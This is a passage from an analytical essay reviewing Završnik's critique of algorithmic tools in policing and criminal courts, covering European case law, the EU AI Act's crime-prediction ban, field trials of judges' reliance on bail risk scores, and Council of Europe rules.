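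His example is the trade in securities built on risky American mortgages, which impoverished many people but which the public came to regard as bad luck. Much of that trade was legal, so police software could not have flagged it unless a legislature had first made it a crime. Tax evasion and bribery would be better examples, because they are already crimes and seldom lead to a call to the police. Prediction could even help detect them. A tax office that scores companies for signs of fraud uses much the same technique on people whom police patrols never meet.

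### Secret monitoring and the right to a remedy

In 2013 a 17-year-old girl in Chicago learned that she was on the heat list, although the police had not told her. Gorner reported that she had been arrested only once, years earlier. If she had not found out about the listing, she could not have complained to anyone. Završnik argues that hidden automated monitoring deprives people of the right to an effective remedy under Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

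He relies on *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian mobile operators had to install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. Zakharov, a magazine editor, could not prove that anyone had listened to his. Russian law did not require the authorities to tell people about interception, even afterwards. People could get a remedy only if they had some evidence of interception, which they usually got only if prosecutors used the recordings against them in a criminal case.

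The Strasbourg Court let Zakharov challenge the surveillance system as a whole and found a violation of Article 8. It treated the lack of a remedy as part of that violation and did not rule separately on Article 13. It did not require the police to notify everyone under surveillance. A state can keep surveillance secret if anyone who suspects they are being watched can ask an independent body to investigate without first having to prove it. For a police risk list, this could mean a regulator who checks whether a person is on it and whether the entry is justified.

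A regulator can do this only if someone can explain why the software picked the person. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), a Belgian case about airline passenger data. An EU directive lets authorities compare passengers with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them or their weighting without human intervention and review.

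The court gave a second reason that closely resembles Završnik's argument. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter. The court also required a person to review each match individually. In 2018 and 2019, such reviews cleared at least five of every six people whom the automated checks had flagged. However, the ruling interprets only one directive and does not ban self-learning systems from police work in general.

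A February 2023 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt more directly with ordinary policing. It concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them together for signs of future crime. Hesse's police were using this power thousands of times a year, according to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Hamburg's police had not yet used it.

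The court found both powers unconstitutional because the laws placed almost no limits on the data or the methods. Police could have used self-learning systems to predict how dangerous a person was. The court also worried that the software could lead police to treat innocent people as suspects merely because their data was in a police file. The police lacked the technology for this, but that did not matter because the laws would have allowed them to use it later.

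The Federal Constitutional Court did not ban automated analysis, but it required stronger justification for methods that intrude more deeply into people's lives. Police may run an intrusive analysis only if there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. They need less justification for a search that finds only what officers could have found more slowly by hand, or for a tool that only identifies dangerous places and produces no personal information. The ruling gives Završnik much of what he wants, because police must meet a threshold before they act on a prediction, whether or not the person has been charged with a crime.

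### What the EU ban on crime prediction covers

The EU AI Act has since banned, in Article 5(1)(d), the sale and use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Holla, traces the ban to the presumption of innocence and human dignity. EU lawmakers have therefore adopted something close to Završnik's wider use of the presumption, which goes further than Article 6(2) of the Convention.

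The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Such a system falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI.

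CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists other exclusions from the ban, as described in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. The ban does not cover predictions about companies and other legal entities, so the tax office in the earlier example could keep scoring companies for fraud. It also does not cover predictions about administrative offences or places. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

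Neither of Završnik's examples clearly falls under the ban. The first Chicago model predicted who would be killed, while the ban concerns the risk of committing a crime. Later versions predicted whether someone would be involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim, which is closer to what the ban covers. Police also reviewed the first list using their own intelligence, so they could argue they had not relied solely on profiling. The German sleeper search relied on religion, age and origin, which is the kind of profiling the ban is meant to stop. But a filter that only applies rules written by officials may not count as an AI system under the Act, whose definition is narrower in this respect than the one Završnik uses.

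The ban's distinction between people and places may matter most in practice. In Britain, which is outside the EU, far more of the police forces in Amnesty's report had used place-based tools than tools that assess individuals. The guidelines count place of residence among the personal characteristics that the ban covers, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Police in an EU country therefore may not use AI to label a man a likely burglar solely because of the street he lives on, but the ban does not stop them from using it to send more patrols there.

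## Human judgment and the legal safeguards proposed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge had been free to disagree with the COMPAS scores. Završnik thinks this freedom protects defendants very little. He says the court overlooked automation bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to a machine's recommendation. In his view, judges find it extremely hard to reject advice from a high-tech tool, even when they know it may be wrong.

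Završnik supports this with an aerospace-engineering paper on decisions people must make quickly and a law-review article criticising the Loomis ruling. Neither is a field study of judges using risk scores. In the field studies that now exist, judges reject the tools' advice quite often.

### How often judges reject a tool's advice

The clearest test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide at a first hearing whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go home on a signed promise to return. It used the Public Safety Assessment, the Arnold Foundation tool that Završnik mentions. The tool calculates risk scores from a person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

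*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial, explains that a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. This made it essentially random whether the judge saw the tool's report. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups.

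| | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) | Judge did not see it (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge did not require it | 162 of 335 (48%) | 195 of 344 (57%) |
| Tool recommended no cash bail, judge required it | 70 of 613 (11%) | 89 of 599 (15%) |
| All disagreements | 232 (24.5%) | 284 (30.1%) |

Judges agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without seeing its advice, so the gap between the two groups is the better measure of its influence. Seeing the advice reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but judges who saw it still rejected almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail. This is hard to reconcile with Završnik's claim that rejecting a machine's advice is extremely burdensome.

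The advice also did not noticeably improve the judges' predictions of who would miss court or commit a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

A second trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges decided from written files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer, so one might expect them to rely on a tool more. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that judges set cash bail although the tool recommended release in 46.1% of all cases where they saw its advice, and in 52.7% of all cases where they did not. When the tool recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation therefore still set cash bail about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for judges who did not see it.

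The tool was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin but more lenient than them in Utah, where many defendants would have been better off if the judge had given it more weight.

*Man and machine*, the 2026 review, finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool introduced in 2003 fell over time. The review puts the rate at which judges in the Dane County trial followed the tool at 70%, but the trial's own figures give 75.5%. The lower figure is roughly how often judges' decisions matched the tool's advice when they had not seen it.

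These results weaken Završnik's general claim, but they do not establish how judges respond to a tool like COMPAS. The report that judges received in the trials listed the facts behind each score, so a judge could see why the tool had rated someone as risky and disagree with it. A judge has less basis for disagreeing when the score's calculation is secret. An average across cases also cannot show whether the judge in Loomis's case deferred to the tool.

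Judges may also differ in how they respond to a tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' responsiveness can change the effect that researchers measure. Nearly all the good field evidence is American, so little is known about how European judges would react.

### Decisions without a human

Završnik also writes that judicial decisions made entirely by an algorithmic tool "can never be legal" under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the data-protection law for police and criminal courts.

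Article 11 of the directive is less absolute than Završnik's "never". It requires member states to prohibit a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. But EU or national law may authorise such a decision if it provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Završnik describes this exception in the sentence before he says "never".

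Article 11 could allow, for example, a national law under which software issues speeding fines from camera images and any driver can ask an officer to review the fine. It sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion, and bans profiling that leads to discrimination on those grounds.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a much bigger obstacle to prison sentences issued by software than Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. Article 6 of the Convention entitles the defendant to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and it is difficult to see how a program could provide one. Završnik is therefore probably right about criminal judgments, but Article 11 alone is not enough to establish his conclusion.

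He also relies on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a similar right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Unlike the directive, the GDPR covers civil cases, including Estonia's computer-generated orders in small claims.

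Both laws leave open how much a human must do before a decision is no longer solely automated. Regulators look for meaningful human involvement, because a clerk who signs every recommendation without reading it adds no judgment. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

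The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would have owed no explanation if the bank alone had made the decision.

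The ruling interprets the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses similar wording. If the same reasoning applied there, Maja's score of 8 out of 10 in the earlier example could itself count as a decision. The state would then need a law that authorised the scoring and gave her a right to human intervention.

Evidence like the Dane County trial would be needed to determine whether judges "draw strongly" on a score. Judges who reject nearly half of a tool's recommendations for cash bail probably do not. The Kansas rule in *Walls* comes closer to strong reliance, because the judge's options depended on the rating. But a defendant would struggle to prove how much weight judges give a score unless the courts record how often they depart from it. Data-protection authorities could do little to help, since neither law lets them supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

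### Whether discretion makes justice fairer

Završnik wants judges to keep their discretion because people can bend a rule when it leads to a bad result. He draws on the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book about automated welfare systems. Eubanks explains that removing discretion from welfare offices looked like a way to stop caseworkers discriminating against African Americans. But it also stopped caseworkers from making exceptions. In Indiana, one of Eubanks's cases, people lost benefits because an automated system treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, when a caseworker who knew the family might have phoned them.

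His second example is mandatory sentencing laws in the United States. Conservatives who wanted tougher sentences supported them, but so did some civil-rights activists who thought judges used their discretion against Black defendants. Završnik says the laws made criminal justice fairer in one sense, because they punished all defendants harshly. He adds that racial disparity has worsened over the past thirty years.

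These two claims are hard to reconcile. One likely explanation is that prosecutors could still choose whether to bring a charge that carried a mandatory minimum, so much of the discretion moved from judges, who give reasons in open court, to prosecutors, who usually do not.

A mandatory minimum binds the judge, while the risk scores Završnik discusses are mostly advisory. Both of his examples are good arguments against making a score binding, but weaker ones against letting a judge see it.

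Human discretion is also prone to bias. *Man and machine* describes experiments in which judges were influenced by irrelevant numbers and by whether a defendant belonged to their own group. Asylum judges randomly assigned similar cases reached very different results. In one bail experiment, a rule using only two factors best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of participants, and a study of two British courts found a similar pattern. Judges usually say they consider many more factors. A judge's reasoning can therefore be opaque too, although the judge must give reasons that a higher court can review.

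When Virginia's judges departed from their sentencing tool, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Age, marital status and employment also affected departures, usually towards leniency. Another American study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than a bail tool when they overruled it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether a defendant would cause trouble.

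Završnik is right that a judge should be able to overrule a tool's score, but that power alone does not make the result fairer. Courts could require judges to give a short reason each time they depart from the score, then check the departures for patterns. Judges could still make an exception for a defendant who missed a hearing because of a hospital stay, and the checks would reveal a judge who makes exceptions mainly for white defendants.

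### What Završnik proposes

Završnik's closing discussion is much less specific than his argument about fair trials. He wants lawyers and other social scientists to work more closely with computer scientists. He suggests tracing responsibility from the people who clean the data and write the code through to the public body that uses the system. He also recommends learning from other sectors, which is why he discusses welfare.

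Završnik does not say who should carry out these safeguards or what should happen to a system that fails. He doubts that tracing responsibility will always lead to someone who can be held liable. As more companies contribute to a system, it becomes harder to tell who caused an error, and none of them may have done enough wrong to meet the existing legal thresholds. He also thinks it may be unjust to punish someone for a risk that society has accepted because the activity is generally useful. That leaves a defendant like Maja with no clear person to sue. It would be simpler to hold the court or police force that uses a score responsible for it, whatever the supplier did.

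Završnik also doubts that lists of affected rights are enough, although he provides one himself. An AI system can affect almost any right, depending on where it is used, so a list will always leave something out. He also worries about damage that these lists miss, such as a shift of power between courts, governments and private companies. This is a fair warning, but a judge in Maja's case needs a rule to apply. Završnik's proposal to let the defence examine the data and rules behind a score is more useful to that judge than anything in his conclusion.

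Završnik cites New York City's 2018 law on automated decisions as an example of reform and says it set up a task force to monitor the city's algorithms. The task force's job was only to make recommendations. It reported in November 2019, after some members had complained that the city would not give them enough information about the systems it used.

### Council of Europe rules

The Council of Europe has moved gradually from studying the problem to writing a treaty. Završnik takes much of his framework from the Council's 2017 study on automated data processing, which lists eight groups of rights that algorithms may affect. According to the study, remedies are difficult because people may not know that a system made the decision or whom to complain to.

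The 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems addresses such concerns through five principles, which cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and control by the user. Under the last principle, which addresses automation bias most directly, judges should be able to review the data behind a result and should not have to follow it. But the charter is not binding, and the Wisconsin judge in Loomis's case was already free not to follow the result.

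In April 2020, two months after Završnik's article came out, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a recommendation on the human-rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Završnik knew it only as a draft from June 2019. In it, the committee asks states to assess those impacts and to make sure that people can contest decisions. The recommendation covers all sectors and is non-binding.

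The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, looked specifically at criminal justice. In *Justice by algorithm*, the report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, Cilevičs (2020) shares Završnik's concern about over-reliance. He suggests that judges and police officers may rely too heavily on a system because they lack time or resources, do not understand it, or are reluctant to contradict it.

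His main European example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, developed with Cambridge researchers using data on 104,000 arrested people. It sorted suspects by their risk of serious reoffending, and those at medium risk could join a four-month programme instead of facing prosecution. Cilevičs cites researchers who could not rule out that officers would leave risky decisions to the algorithm and gradually lose their own judgment, though they did not measure whether this happened.

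Cilevičs proposes much more specific steps than Završnik does. He says states should keep a register of every AI application in the public sector and confirm that a new one works before using it. Public bodies should have their own experts and refuse any system they cannot examine and test on site. This would exclude a tool like COMPAS if its developer kept the method secret from the court. His report does not cite Završnik, and nothing in it suggests that Završnik's article influenced these proposals.

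The Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first of these texts designed to bind states. It requires them to give people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". This wording avoids the difficulty with "solely" in EU data-protection law, because it would cover a judge who relied heavily on a risk score but signed the sentence personally.

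The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. That ratification does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Of the countries with secret case-assignment software in Završnik's article, Georgia has signed, Poland and Slovakia belong to the EU, and Serbia has not signed.

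### The AI Act's rules for police and courts

The EU AI Act already has more detailed rules on paper. It bans some crime-prediction practices and classifies many other police and court systems as high-risk. The high-risk category includes tools that estimate whether someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime, so it would have covered the first Chicago heat list. It also includes systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

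The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make the system record what it does. The developer must also design it so that a person can oversee it and disregard its output. The Act names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This requirement addresses the problem Završnik raised, though the trials suggest that awareness may matter less than whether a judge can see the reasons for a score.

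Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using most high-risk systems. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the final choice. The explanation would provide part of what Maja's lawyer would need, but the right does not include access to the model, and EU or national law may restrict this right.

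Like the German sleeper search, a points questionnaire such as the one in *Walls* may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system and so escape these duties. This gap could be large, because *Man and machine* found that most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods, and identified only one, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that used advanced machine learning. Case-assignment software may also escape the duties if a court can show that it is purely administrative.

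The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police and court systems.
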